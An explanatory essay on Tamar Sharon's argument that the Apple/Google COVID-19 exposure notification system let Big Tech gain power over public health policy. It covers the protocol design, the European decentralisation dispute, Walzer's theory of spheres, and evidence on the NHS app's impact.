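# Tamar Sharon on the Apple/Google contact-tracing system and Big Tech's role in health policy

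## How the Apple/Google system worked and why privacy experts welcomed it

Digital contact tracing means using phones to find and warn people who were near someone who later tested positive for an infection. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments around the world set out to build apps to do this. On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones, announced that they would supply the underlying technology. Health authorities could build their own apps on the companies' application programming interface (API), a set of functions that a system lets other software use on terms its owner sets. The companies at first called this contact tracing, but within two weeks changed the name to Exposure Notification.

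Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, had been writing about technology companies' move into health research since 2016. In *Blind-sided by privacy?*, Sharon (2020) argued that the Apple/Google system could protect privacy and still give two unelected companies power over public health policy. Sharon largely took the system's privacy protections at face value.

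### What tracers do, and the part a phone can do

A contact tracer interviews someone who has tested positive, works out whom that person may have infected, and gets in touch with them. Identifying those contacts takes judgement about which room people shared, what they were doing there and for how long. As Sharon points out, much of the job comes afterwards, when the tracer has to win enough trust that people will follow advice to quarantine, and then check that they have food, childcare and a way to isolate in a small flat. An app can find and notify contacts, but it can do little of the other work.

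Governments wanted help finding and notifying contacts because the virus was spreading faster than interviewers could trace it. In *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) wrote that interviews need trained staff, whom a health service cannot recruit quickly, and that even a long interview misses some contacts, since people cannot name a stranger they sat beside on the bus. Speed also mattered because people with COVID-19 can infect others before they have symptoms. Hogan, Macedo and colleagues (2021), in *Contact Tracing Apps*, cite a study in which 44% of onward infections happened in that period. A contact notified three days late may already have passed the virus on. Troncoso and colleagues still described their own app as a complement to human tracers, not a substitute.

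Some early systems, such as those in China and South Korea, used location data. Many European governments preferred Bluetooth, a short-range radio that lets two phones record that they were close without recording where. Signal strength is only a rough measure of distance, which greatly affects the apps' medical value but not how the protocol works.

### One encounter, two designs

Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, sit near each other on a train for half an hour, and both have switched on an app that uses the Apple/Google system.

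Each day Ben's phone generates a random secret daily key. From that key it computes a series of identifiers with a public formula, identifier = *f*(key, *i*), where *i* is the number of the interval within the day. The identifier changes about every 15 minutes, and the phone broadcasts the current one several times a second. Anna's phone scans for identifiers at least every five minutes and stores those it receives, along with the time and signal strength. Ben's phone does the same with Anna's identifiers. Neither record contains a name, phone number or location. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020), the phone's Bluetooth address changes at the same time as the identifier, so that somebody with a receiver cannot link the identifiers and track Ben.

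A few days later Ben tests positive. Each health authority decided how users should prove a diagnosis; in Switzerland, a doctor gave the patient a single-use code. The phone sends nothing until Ben enters the code and consents. It then uploads its own daily keys for the past 14 days to the health authority's server.

At least once a day, Anna's phone downloads the new keys from that server. It applies the same public formula to each key to regenerate the identifiers, including those Ben's phone broadcast, and checks them against the ones it stored on the train. If it finds a match, it computes a risk score from the length of the contact, the signal strength and a few other details, using weights set by the health authority. The Swiss threshold was more than 15 minutes at less than two metres. If the contact exceeds the threshold, Anna gets a warning with the day of the contact and advice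 on what to do. The warning does not mention Ben, although someone who sat near only one person that day could probably guess who it was.

This design is decentralised because contact data stay on each phone, and the phone itself checks for a match. In a centralised design, contact data go to a public authority's server, and the authority decides whom to warn. In the main versions that Troncoso and colleagues analysed, the server holds a permanent pseudonym for every user, derives the changing identifiers from it and sends them to the phones. On the train, the phones broadcast and store these identifiers much as they do in the decentralised design. But when Ben tests positive, his phone uploads the identifiers it *received*, including Anna's, with times and durations. The server turns each of these back into a permanent pseudonym, estimates the exposure and triggers a warning to Anna.

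Most of what privacy experts cared about follows from what an infected patient shares. In the decentralised design, the patient publishes what their phone sent, so the health authority gets a list of random keys from people it already knows are infected. It does not learn that Anna was exposed unless she calls for advice. In the centralised design, the patient hands over what their phone picked up, so the authority learns that Anna's pseudonym was near Ben's, when, and for how long. Every further patient adds another list, and together the lists form a map of who meets whom. Troncoso and colleagues thought pseudonyms gave little protection here, because anyone with another partial map that includes names can match the two. Whoever controls the server's keys could also recognise a particular phone from identifiers that a receiver had recorded anywhere.

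The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman (2020) explains in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* that Singapore's authorities could recover phone numbers and identities from the pseudonyms in the national app, TraceTogether, without any matching. By Hoepman's own account, a phone using TraceTogether handed over its list of contacts only after a positive test, so Hoepman's claim that centralised systems record all contacts of all users in a central database, whether or not anyone is ill, is overstated.

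The decentralised design also leaks information, but to different people, because it sends Ben's daily keys to every phone in the system. Someone with receivers around a city could use those keys to recompute Ben's identifiers and find out where and when the receivers had picked them up. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay argued in April 2020 that decentralisation opened new lines of attack on privacy. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) agrees with him, because the design favours the person receiving the warning over the patient. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged the eavesdropping problem and, as a partial fix, proposed splitting each identifier over several broadcasts so that a brief or distant listener would not collect enough pieces. Which design is more private therefore depends on whether one worries more about the state or about a technically skilled neighbour,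 and in the spring of 2020 most of the European researchers who spoke up were worried about the state.

### Why the apps needed the API

Any competent team could have built this cryptography into an ordinary app without Apple's or Google's help, but the app also needed to use Bluetooth all day. Both companies' operating systems stopped apps from using Bluetooth unless they were active, as Telecoms.com explained in *Apple and Google release jointly developed exposure notification API*. The restriction was tightest on iPhones. An app limited in this way would miss the train ride, because Anna's phone was in a coat pocket with the screen off. Hoepman writes that Apple refused to grant tracing apps the permissions they needed.

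The API removed the obstacle by moving most of the work into the operating system, which now generated the keys, broadcast and recorded the identifiers, and did the matching. The app requested the results, showed the warning and handled the upload. This arrangement had no background limits and used less battery, according to the overview *Contact Tracing* (2020), and it let iPhones and Android phones recognise one another. Only apps from public health authorities that accepted the companies' conditions could use the API. Several governments came to resent those conditions, which included a ban on requesting the user's location.

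### The quarrel in Europe

While the companies were preparing their announcement, European researchers were arguing over the same design choice. The Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing consortium (PEPP-PT) launched publicly on 1 April 2020, offering common technical standards for national apps. It involved 130 organisations from eight countries, according to Swissinfo, and had influence with several governments. Its stated aim was to "fully protect privacy" (*Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App*, 2021) while making the response to the pandemic as fast as possible.

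PEPP-PT began as an umbrella for several approaches, including Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T), developed by a group of academics around Carmela Troncoso at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. The group published the first version of DP-3T on 3 April. Over the next two weeks they came to believe that the consortium was steering towards a centralised design and was not being candid about it. On 17 April Marcel Salathé, an EPFL epidemiologist and co-author of DP-3T, left PEPP-PT, tweeting that it was "not open enough, and it is not transparent enough". CISPA, a German research centre for information security, withdrew the next day. A DP-3T developer wrote to The Register (2020) that PEPP-PT was "a horrible privacy-invasive solution". According to CoinDesk's *European Contact Tracing Consortium Faces Wave of Defections Over Centralization Concerns*,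 the consortium said that governments were already declaring that they would build on its principles and the various protocols it offered.

The companies' announcement came during this dispute and favoured the dissidents. Like DP-3T, the Apple/Google system used Bluetooth and no location data, had phones generate their own changing identifiers, uploaded keys only with the patient's consent, and did the matching on the phone. It is hard to say how much the companies borrowed from DP-3T. They published their draft only a week after the first DP-3T paper, which is little time to design such a system, but talks followed. EPFL's *First pilot for the Google and Apple-based decentralised tracing app* credits Edouard Bugnion, the institute's vice-president for information systems, with a central part in discussions to have the companies adopt DP-3T.

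The companies also improved the design's privacy protections over those weeks. In an early draft, Google's *Contact Tracing Bluetooth Specification*, each phone derived all its daily keys from one permanent key, so anyone who extracted that key could have worked out every identifier the phone had ever sent. In the revision of 22 April, the phone instead generated a new key every 24 hours.

The companies' design still did not match DP-3T exactly. It was very similar to the hybrid, one of three variants that Troncoso and colleagues described, but they recommended a new key every two or four hours, while Apple and Google used one a day. Anyone who downloads Ben's daily key can link everything his phone broadcast that day. Two-hour keys would limit this linking to two-hour periods and let Ben withhold the keys for Friday evening.

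### Praise, and Hoepman's objection

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, immediately welcomed the plan, tweeting that it seemed to "tick the right boxes" on user choice, data protection by design and interoperability across Europe. Salathé called it "a no-brainer", since the API included most of what DP-3T had proposed. His endorsement deserves slightly less weight because he had helped to write the design he was praising, whereas the Supervisor had no such stake in it.

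Privacy experts welcomed the system because the protection was built into its design. Many of them remembered how governments had expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 and then kept it. The *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), which researchers signed on 19 April, warned that tracing systems could also lead to lasting surveillance through "mission creep", the gradual use of data for purposes beyond the first one. A law against misuse can be repealed and a ministry can break its word, but no later government can demand a list of contacts that the server never received. One privacy consultant, whom Sharon quotes, called Apple and Google "the most efficient privacy regulators in the world". That praise comes close to describing Sharon's own concern, because regulating is normally a government's job.

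Hoepman, who works at the same university as Sharon, was not persuaded. In two blog posts in April 2020, and later in the *Critique*, he argued that building tracing into the operating system creates a dormant means of mass surveillance. Users can remove a tracing app and its code, but they can't realistically delete an operating system, so the most they can do is turn off a setting, which leaves the code on the phone. The same code is on most modern smartphones in the world, and the companies could activate it to record who was close to whom with what Hoepman calls "the flip of a virtual switch".

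Hoepman also showed that the system was less firmly decentralised than it looked. The API requires the user's permission before an app takes the phone's own keys, but not before the app checks for matches. An app could therefore report every match to a central server, along with the user's identity, without the user noticing. The police could also treat a murder victim's phone as "infected" to see whose phones had been near it. The only safeguard against such uses was the companies' vetting of apps.

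Hoepman grants that a malicious app built without the API could do all this and more. This weakens the second argument somewhat, because the API extends the reach of the danger but does not create it. The point about permanence is harder to answer. Apple and Google promised to disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed, and they kept tracing off by default. The public had little means of checking these promises, because the API's code, like most of the operating system around it, was closed to outside inspection. The experts who preferred a technical guarantee to a government's word had got one against governments, but they still had to trust the two companies.

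The objection did not delay the launch. Apple and Google released the API on 20 May 2020. By then, 22 countries and three US states had expressed interest, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple and Google launch COVID-19 contact tracing technology* (2020). "What we've built is not an app," the companies said in their joint statement, adding that public health agencies would now take the lead. Five days later, Switzerland began the first large pilot, offering its SwissCovid app to several thousand soldiers, hospital workers, civil servants and university staff.

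## Sharon's argument from Michael Walzer's theory of justice

Sharon thinks there would be something wrong with the Apple/Google system even if the privacy experts were right and it leaked nothing important. To explain why, she uses a theory that the American political philosopher Michael Walzer set out in *Spheres of Justice* (1983).

### Complex equality

A society hands out many kinds of goods, such as medical care, money, jobs and political power, and few people think one rule should govern them all. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) explain in *Sphere transgressions* that, for Walzer, each sphere of social life has a main good, and what that good means to the people who share it determines how they should distribute it. Medical care should go to those who need it. In the market, goods change hands by free exchange. Employers should fill jobs on merit, and political power should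 go to those who can persuade their fellow citizens, all of whom count as equals.

On this view, inequality within a sphere is not unjust. If a woman wins an election because she argues better than her opponent, she gains more political power than he has, and he has no complaint. But suppose both later need the same operation, and his case is more urgent. If she goes first because she is a minister, he does have a complaint, because priority for treatment should depend on need, not political success. He would have the same complaint if she had paid to go first.

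Walzer calls a good "dominant" when the people who have it can "command a wide range of other goods" just because they have it. His ideal, complex equality, allows considerable inequality within each sphere but prevents success in one sphere from bringing success in another. When the same people are the most successful in every sphere, Walzer calls it tyranny, an idea he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Pascal.

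### The argument step by step

Walzer did not describe a sphere of digital goods, so Sharon adds one. She does not number her premises, but the argument of the 2020 paper runs roughly like this:

1. A just society keeps its spheres relatively separate, so an advantage in one should not turn into power in another.
2. Apple and Google have a large advantage in the sphere of digital goods, and they came by it legitimately.
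3. As medicine and government digitise, they come to want what these companies have, so digital expertise becomes a dominant good.
4. Through the contact-tracing system, the companies turned their expertise into influence over public health, where authority should come from knowledge of epidemiology.
5. Through the same system, they turned it into power over public policy, where authority should come from democratic accountability.
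6. The companies therefore transgressed two spheres, and the power they gained there is illegitimate, however well the system protects privacy.

Premise 1 is Walzer's, so anyone who rejects his theory can reject the argument there. Premises 3 to 5 are claims about what happened, so evidence can count against them. No premise is about privacy or assumes bad motives, so the conclusion would still follow even if the cryptography were better and Apple and Google had acted purely out of public spirit.

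Sharon finds technology companies' move into politics more worrying than their move into medicine, even though it tends to happen without conflict because policymakers often invite the companies in. In mid-March 2020, the White House invited representatives of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to meetings of its COVID-19 task force. That same week, British officials asked to hear what these companies and Palantir, a data-analysis firm, could offer.

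The contact-tracing system also belongs to a longer trend that Sharon calls the "Googlization of health". Verily, Google's sister company for life sciences, launched a website that asked people about their symptoms and directed them to a testing site. Verily soon began calling the website the "Baseline COVID-19 Pilot Program", after its existing project to collect health data from volunteers for research. Sharon expected the website to start steering users towards clinical trials.

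### Four risks

Sharon's first worry is that companies without medical expertise will crowd out the people who have it. She draws on studies of automation which found that routine professional work involves skills and values that outsiders tend to miss. A phone registers a contact when it picks up a Bluetooth signal, sometimes from 30 metres away or through a wall, and it cannot detect whether a window was open. But any Bluetooth app would have had these problems, including one that a health ministry designed by itself.

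Her other example concerns Apple and Google more directly. Some public health experts wanted a centralised design for medical reasons. It would let staff check the unreliable Bluetooth data and warn only people with a significant exposure, since too many false alarms would teach users to ignore the warnings. According to Sharon, the two companies helped promote a simple view that decentralised systems were private and centralised ones were surveillance, which made the medical reasons easier to overlook.

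The second risk is dependence. As these companies supply more cheap and efficient services, hospitals and schools find it harder to work without them, and the companies get more say in how hospitals and schools work. Riemens gives the example of Google Classroom in *Thinking beyond privacy*, a 2022 article that includes an interview with Sharon. Sharon thought that Google Classroom might have been useful during lockdowns, but that schools had since become too dependent on it.

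The third risk is that unelected people will make public policy. Voters who dislike a health ministry's rules can vote out the government, but they have no similar power over Apple or Google. Sharon argues that the two companies not only contributed expertise but also set the conditions under which tracing apps could exist.

Finally, large technology companies may build up power across spheres even if each separate deal looks reasonable. This risk is the closest to what Walzer meant by tyranny, and it is easy to miss because bodies such as health regulators and school boards each oversee only one sphere. Stevens and colleagues list the companies' moves into classrooms, farming, transport, finance and law, and their research group tracks such moves in a public database, the Sphere Transgression Watch.

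### Gifts and gratitude

Much of what technology companies did in the spring of 2020 seemed generous. Google gave laptops and Wi-Fi hotspots to households in California so that children could study at home, and the state's governor responded, "We need more Googles". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked people to imagine life without Amazon and said, "let's be a little bit grateful". Sharon credits his remarks to a *Wall Street Journal* article of 27 March, but Fox News reported almost the same words from a livestreamed speech to the Economic Club of New York in mid-April. In May the governor of New York announced that Schmidt would chair a commission on the state's use of technology after the pandemic.

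Sharon agrees that gratitude is a natural response to charity. "Gratitude, however, has no place in a social contract," she writes. People entitled to a public service can demand it and can vote against a government that fails to provide it, whereas those who receive a gift can only thank the giver, who may stop giving at any time.

Sharon takes further points from the sociologist Lindsey McGoey's study of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. A very large donor can pull money and attention towards its favourite causes and away from others, though it spends little on health compared with governments. Donors also get tax relief, so the public pays for part of each gift without a say in where it goes.

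The point about withdrawal applies to the contact-tracing system. Apple and Google offered the API on their own terms, and Sharon worries that public health then depends on a company's continued goodwill. Some of the other points do not apply, since the system was not a donation of money and Sharon mentions no tax relief from it.

### What Sharon says about privacy

Sharon calls privacy "an important intrinsic and instrumental value", meaning that it matters both in itself and for what it makes possible, though the paper's title could easily be read as an attack on it. She mainly argues that a debate about privacy alone will miss the four risks. That seems right, since none of them requires a data leak.

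She also suggests that privacy-friendliness "may actually *facilitate* sphere transgression". Critics of Google's involvement in health usually object that the company wants people's data. A system that sends Google no contact data removes that objection, and the experts who had campaigned for such a design end up recommending the company's product. Riemens goes further, writing that privacy might work as a "smokescreen".

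The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Sharon says the privacy experts' campaign for decentralised designs did much to win over European governments. But those governments also needed the API for their apps to work properly on iPhones, so they might have adopted it without any praise from privacy experts. And although Hoepman objected to the system on privacy grounds, he still saw clearly how much it left to the companies' discretion.

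### Why "market against health" is too narrow

In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, Sharon (2021) argues that the more familiar objection to technology companies in medicine, that they want profit and health should not be for sale, identifies only part of the problem. "Hostile worlds" is the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's name for the view that the market should be kept apart from the rest of life because market values corrupt whatever they touch. Walzer partly shared this concern. By the 1980s he thought liberalism had done well at limiting the power of the state but less well at limiting the power of wealth.

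Sharon questions this view because the companies and their partners seldom justify themselves in market terms. Apple's Tim Cook said of ResearchKit, software for running medical studies on iPhones, "There's no business model there." Apple also talked about democratising medical information, and Verily talked about helping doctors cope with large amounts of data.

Critics usually dismiss such talk as a cover for profit. Sharon grants that it sometimes is, and that public statements don't reveal real motives. But people outside the companies talk the same way. For example, the protocol of a Parkinson's study that Verily runs with the medical centre of Sharon's university states that Verily's "analytics capabilities" should help researchers answer valuable questions.

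Sharon sorts these justifications using the "orders of worth" described by the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. An order of worth is a shared vocabulary for defending one's actions by appeal to a particular idea of the common good. The civic order is based on equality and participation, the industrial order on efficiency and technical skill, and the market order on wealth. Boltanski and Thévenot don't rank the orders, so Sharon uses Walzer's theory to judge when an order has become too powerful in the wrong sphere.

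Even an attractive order can do harm this way. Treating patients as equal partners has reduced paternalism in medicine, but Sharon asks whether it might also weaken the habit of caring for vulnerable people. She fears the industrial order most. If data skills count as medical expertise, the people who have them start to decide what medicine should study. Alphabet, Google's parent company, became involved in Parkinson's research at several levels, and Sharon notes that this coincided with co-founder Sergey Brin's discovery that he carries a hereditary form of the disease. Even if Brin's interest has nothing to do with profit, one person's genetic risk is a poor basis for deciding what to research.

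Sharon's other example of what she calls "industrial tyranny" is the contact-tracing system. The "market against health" critique hardly applies there because the companies were not selling anyone's health data. Companies that make themselves indispensable may well profit eventually, as a defender of the critique could reply, but that doesn't explain why scientists and hospital managers welcome them.

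### Is the digital a sphere?

Medicine and politics are recognisable areas of life with their own institutions. It is less clear that "the digital" is one, since hospitals, schools and parliaments all run on software. Stevens and colleagues raise this objection themselves and wonder whether the digital is better described as a layer running through every sphere. They leave the question open, but defend the separate sphere as a simplification that helps people notice a problem. They give it a main good (digital products and expertise) and a principle of distribution (a form of merit). At a panel in Amsterdam, Sharon called a sphere transgression a "red flag" that deserves further investigation, according to a summary by the city's Institute for Advanced Study.

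That position is sensible, but it weakens the argument, because a red flag is only a reason to investigate and step 6 is a conclusion. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs to explain when using a skill in another sphere becomes power over that sphere. An architect who designs a hospital brings outside expertise into medicine, but nobody objects, because the architect doesn't decide whom the hospital treats. On this test, the problem with the Apple/Google system is the conditions that came with it.

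A second difficulty is with Sharon's claim that the companies converted their expertise. Stevens and colleagues insist on this point to distinguish their framework from theories of market or platform power. The claim sounds plausible for a hospital that wants help with its data, but much less so for contact tracing. The academics behind DP-3T had enough expertise to design a very similar protocol themselves, but they didn't control the phones. Sharon partly acknowledges this when she says that governments risked failure if they went ahead without the owners of the two main mobile operating systems.

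Replacing "expertise" with "control of the operating systems" in premises 3 to 5 would fix this. The argument would then no longer need a digital sphere, only an advantage that began outside medicine and politics. But it would much more closely resemble the theories of platform power that Stevens and colleagues wanted to go beyond.

### Was the advantage earned, and can a transgression do good?

Premise 2 is generous to the companies, and Stevens and colleagues qualify it in a note. They concede that technology companies have also succeeded by treating customers manipulatively and unlawfully, running services at a loss to win a market, and buying up smaller rivals. They claim only that many people see the companies' success as mainly earned.

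The conclusion does not depend on the companies having won their advantage fairly. If premise 1 forbids turning a fair advantage into power elsewhere, it surely forbids doing so with an unfair one. A court ruling that Apple or Google had broken competition law would therefore weaken premise 2 but not step 6. Breaking up a monopoly would not solve the problem either, because a company that had won its position fairly could still end up setting health policy.

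The possibility of good transgressions is harder to deal with. In *Smell test*, Ortolani (2023) examines how technology companies resolve legal disputes. Some help to modernise the existing courts, which Ortolani counts as technology moving into the sphere of law. Others set up their own adjudicating bodies, which he sees as a "counter-transgression", in which law moves into the sphere of digital goods. Stevens and colleagues give the example of Facebook's Oversight Board and use it to ask whether some transgressions have good effects.

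Similarly, health authorities set the weights in the contact-tracing risk score, so epidemiological judgement became part of software that Apple and Google owned. Stevens also interviewed medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who worked with Apple's ResearchKit, and found that they used various tactics to make it serve their own needs rather than simply welcoming or resisting it.

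Sharon can accept all this. In her 2020 paper, she says that complete separation of spheres may be neither feasible nor desirable, and in the 2021 paper she asks which transgressions might be beneficial. But if some transgressions are beneficial, showing that the companies crossed a boundary does not show that they should have stayed out. Deciding that also requires weighing the lives an app might save against the power its makers gain, and Walzer's theory, as Sharon uses it, provides no way to do this.

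### Sector transgression

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, and several colleagues adapted Sharon's idea in *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022). They define a "sector transgression" as commercial actors becoming involved in areas where their business models, practices and ethics don't fit those of the people already working there. This definition avoids the puzzle about the digital sphere because it doesn't depend on where a company's advantage came from.

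The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. If a company that completely shared a hospital's values came to run it because of its technical skill, Sharon would call that a transgression, but Taylor's group would not. The group's definition covers only commercial actors, which also puts it closer to the market critique that Sharon finds too narrow.

A later commentary by Taylor and colleagues, *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?* (2023), treats these transgressions as a problem of "infrastructural power", the power that comes from owning systems other people rely on. It also finds features of regulatory capture, in which the regulated gain influence over their regulators. "Infrastructural power" describes Apple's and Google's control of the phones better than "expertise" does. The commentary also supports Sharon's bolder suggestion about privacy, since it lists the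 instrumental use of privacy and data protection among the reasons civil society finds sector transgressions hard to resist.

The open-access collection *Transgressive Tech* (Taylor, Martin and de Souza, 2026) extends the idea beyond Europe, with chapters on payments in India, "super-apps" in Indonesia, and COVID apps that displaced Colombia's public health surveillance system.

Taylor's group puts more of the blame on governments than Sharon's 2020 paper does. The 2022 report describes opportunistic companies on the supply side and, on the demand side, states delegating important public functions in an emergency. The commentary adds that EU governments loosened their controls on private providers and became more willing to depend on them in return for efficient infrastructure. Stevens and colleagues now make much the same point, writing that "it takes two to tango". If so, the governments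 that adopted the API share responsibility for the power it gave Apple and Google.

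## What studies of the apps show about their value to public health

When Sharon's paper appeared in July 2020, few apps had been running for long, so her claim that automation would push epidemiological expertise aside was largely a prediction. She made it mainly because Bluetooth takes no account of walls or ventilation, and because an app cannot do the personal side of a tracer's job, which she quotes others as calling "an art as much as a science". The best evidence on both points comes from the NHS COVID-19 app, which launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020 and ran on the Apple/Google system.

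### How well the phones measured risk

The NHS app divided each encounter into windows of up to 30 minutes and gave each window a score:

risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

The proximity term stayed constant up to one metre and then fell with the square of the distance. The infectiousness term depended on how close the encounter was to the start of the patient's symptoms. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, scaled the score so that 15 minutes at two metres from a patient of standard infectiousness counts as 1. The app sent a warning at 1.11. If Anna had sat two metres from Ben on the train for half an hour, she would have scored 2 and received a warning. At three metres she would have scored about 0.9 and received no warning. Opening the train's windows would not have changed either score.

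To test whether the score predicted infection, the researchers checked which of the 7 million contacts warned by the app between April 2021 and February 2022 later reported a positive test. About 240,000 did. The chance that an exposure window led to a reported infection rose almost exactly in proportion to its score. Duration mattered more than closeness. Warned contacts had spent a median of about 40 minutes near the patient, compared with six hours for those who caught the virus.

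Predicting what would happen to a particular person was harder. A near-optimal prediction from the length of exposure and the local infection rate would assign a higher risk to a contact who later reported an infection than to one who did not 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The main limitation that Ferretti and colleagues report, which Sharon had already pointed out, is that being indoors with poor ventilation raises the real risk but not the score. Contact tracers can ask about this, but the researchers note that tracers use the answers only sometimes.

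The study also covers only people who got a warning, so it can't show how many infections the phones missed. *Checking Contact Tracing App Implementations with Bespoke Static Analysis* cites research in which Bluetooth failed to detect exposures indoors. Sharon was right about what the signal leaves out, but the score was still a useful guide to average risk.

### How many contacts an app can register

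An app registers an encounter only if both people use it. If a share *p* of the population uses it and people mix at random, it can register about *p*² of all contacts. That is 4% at 20% uptake and 36% at 60%. In *CoVista*, a 2020 proposal, the Berkeley computer scientists Culler, Dutta and colleagues saw this quadratic growth as a serious concern because even Singapore had reached only 20% uptake.

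Early estimates put regular use of the NHS app at 28% of the population, which means that both people would have been using it in about 8% of contacts. A more reliable count from December 2020 put use at 23%, or about 5% of contacts, and some of those users had switched contact tracing off. Infected users also had to report their result and agree to warn others.

Random mixing is a simplification, however. If half the country had 56% uptake and the other half none, and the two halves never met, average uptake would still be 28%, but the app would register about 16% of contacts. Users do cluster, with higher uptake in rural and better-off areas. This fits Sharon's worry that people without a suitable phone tend to be older or poorer, and so more vulnerable to the virus.

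An app with low coverage can still make a difference because infections multiply. If an app cuts onward infections by just 1% in each round of transmission, the fifteenth round will be about 14% smaller than it would have been, other things being equal.

### Estimates of infections prevented

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated in two ways how many cases the app averted in its first three months. The first used a model based on the number of warnings (about 1.7 million), the share of warned users who later tested positive (6%), the timing of the warnings and how well people quarantined. This gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in that period.

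The second method compared local authorities with different levels of uptake. People in areas with high uptake may also be more likely to wear masks, so a simple comparison could overstate the app's effect. The researchers compared only neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch. Areas with more users had fewer cases, and from this difference the researchers estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

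The second figure comes from an observational comparison of areas, so other differences between them may have inflated it. The first may be too low because it leaves out people who kept their distance to avoid a warning. Wymant and colleagues thought the truth probably lay between the two.

A new version of the app, released at the end of October 2020, provides a further check. It lowered the threshold for a warning, and the number of warnings per case nearly tripled. The estimated effect of the app then rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model would almost automatically produce such a rise because warnings are one of its inputs, but the comparison between areas also showed a larger effect after the change.

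Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the whole first year. For each day they multiplied five quantities:

cases averted = warnings × share infected × share of the infectious period remaining × reduction in risky contacts × size of the chain of infections that would have followed

The researchers estimated that the app prevented about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). They had little data on how much a warning reduced a user's risky contacts, so they assumed a 60% reduction before the Delta variant and 40% afterwards. They also assumed that everything else, including the lockdowns, would have been the same without the app. They could not repeat the comparison between areas because people were travelling more and immunity varied.

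These studies are not independent of one another. The University of Oxford attributes them to the same team from Oxford and the UK Health Security Agency, the body responsible for the app. Several of the researchers had earlier argued for app-based tracing. Hernández-Orallo, Manzoni and colleagues (2022), who were not part of that team, used a separate epidemic model in *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* and judged the deployed apps only moderately effective. The NHS app probably prevented a substantial number of infections, but the figure of a million depends heavily on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning.

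### Whether the app displaced the tracers

Wymant and colleagues found little sign that the app had crowded out human tracing, either by replacing tracers' work or by doing it badly. Users who agreed to warn others reached an average of 4.4 contacts each, compared with 1.8 for each case that human tracers handled. About 6% of the contacts the app reached later tested positive, close to the 6.9% for close contacts whom tracers had found. The app probably also reached more people outside the patient's household, such as strangers on a bus, so the team concluded that its effect mostly added to that of manual tracing.

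Human tracers and the app also failed at different times. Kendall and colleagues found that tracers reached fewer contacts per case when infections surged, because staff were limited, while the app could handle any number. But in the summer of 2021 the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic", and the number of users with contact tracing switched on fell steadily from then on. Sharon had warned that people would stop heeding an app that raised too many alarms.

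Epidemiologists themselves supported contact-tracing apps. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) made the case for them on 31 March 2020, ten days before Apple and Google announced their system. Epidemiologists also helped to define the NHS risk score.

Sharon's point about trust and practical help holds up better. One survey that Wymant and colleagues cite found that only 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while another put adherence above 80%. Their central estimate assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward infections. That figure is therefore the least certain in the calculation, and it is the one that a tracer's phone call or a food delivery is supposed to raise. The researchers wrote that isolation works only with financial support, which the NHS app eventually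 offered a way to claim.

### The French app

France kept a centralised design, so its app might have tested the medical arguments for that design. But the first version, StopCovid, reached only 2.3% of the population, according to *Positioning Digital Tracing Applications in the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. At that level, the *p*² rule implies that both people had the app in about one contact in 1,900. StopCovid's successor, TousAntiCovid, reached far more people, but mainly because they used it to store their vaccination and test certificates.

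No French study comparable to the British ones appears to exist. The nearest is the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2022), which counts warnings but not infections prevented. In November 2021 the app warned 1.9 people for each user who declared a positive test, the same ratio as France's human tracers achieved in the last week of that month. In December, 2.6% of users who declared a positive test had already received a warning, a figure the health ministry considered a minimum. The Direction générale de la santé's later *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2023) reports that the app warned more than 4.3 million people before the government switched tracing off in January 2023.

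These figures can't show which design worked better, because the two countries' apps differed in thresholds, users and access to Bluetooth. They are also a weak test of the medical argument for letting health staff check the data before warnings go out, because the French server applied a fixed rule of distance and time, much as phones did in Britain.

### Whether privacy withheld useful data

In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, the American law professors Bambauer and Ray (2020) argued that the apps' makers had given up too much for privacy. The Covid Watch app at the University of Arizona, which used the Apple/Google system, told users the day of an exposure and a level of risk, but could not tell them where it had happened. Users therefore could not work out whether they had been outdoors, or wearing a mask, or had left the phone in another room. Bambauer and Ray called the app "destined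 to be useless" and wrote that Apple and Google had in effect mandated its poor design.

They wanted apps to combine Bluetooth with location data, since the two methods make different errors, and to let public health experts analyse the results centrally. Laws would limit who could see the data, restrict their use to public health and require that the data be deleted after the crisis. Congress would pass these laws in advance, to take effect when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recognised an epidemic.

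The British results are evidence against calling the Apple/Google system "useless", because the NHS app used it. Bambauer and Ray also rely on South Korea's far lower case numbers, but South Korea differed from the United States in many ways besides its use of data. Their complaint about missing context is stronger, because Ferretti and colleagues later identified the same gap. Location data might show that two people were indoors, but not whether a window was open.

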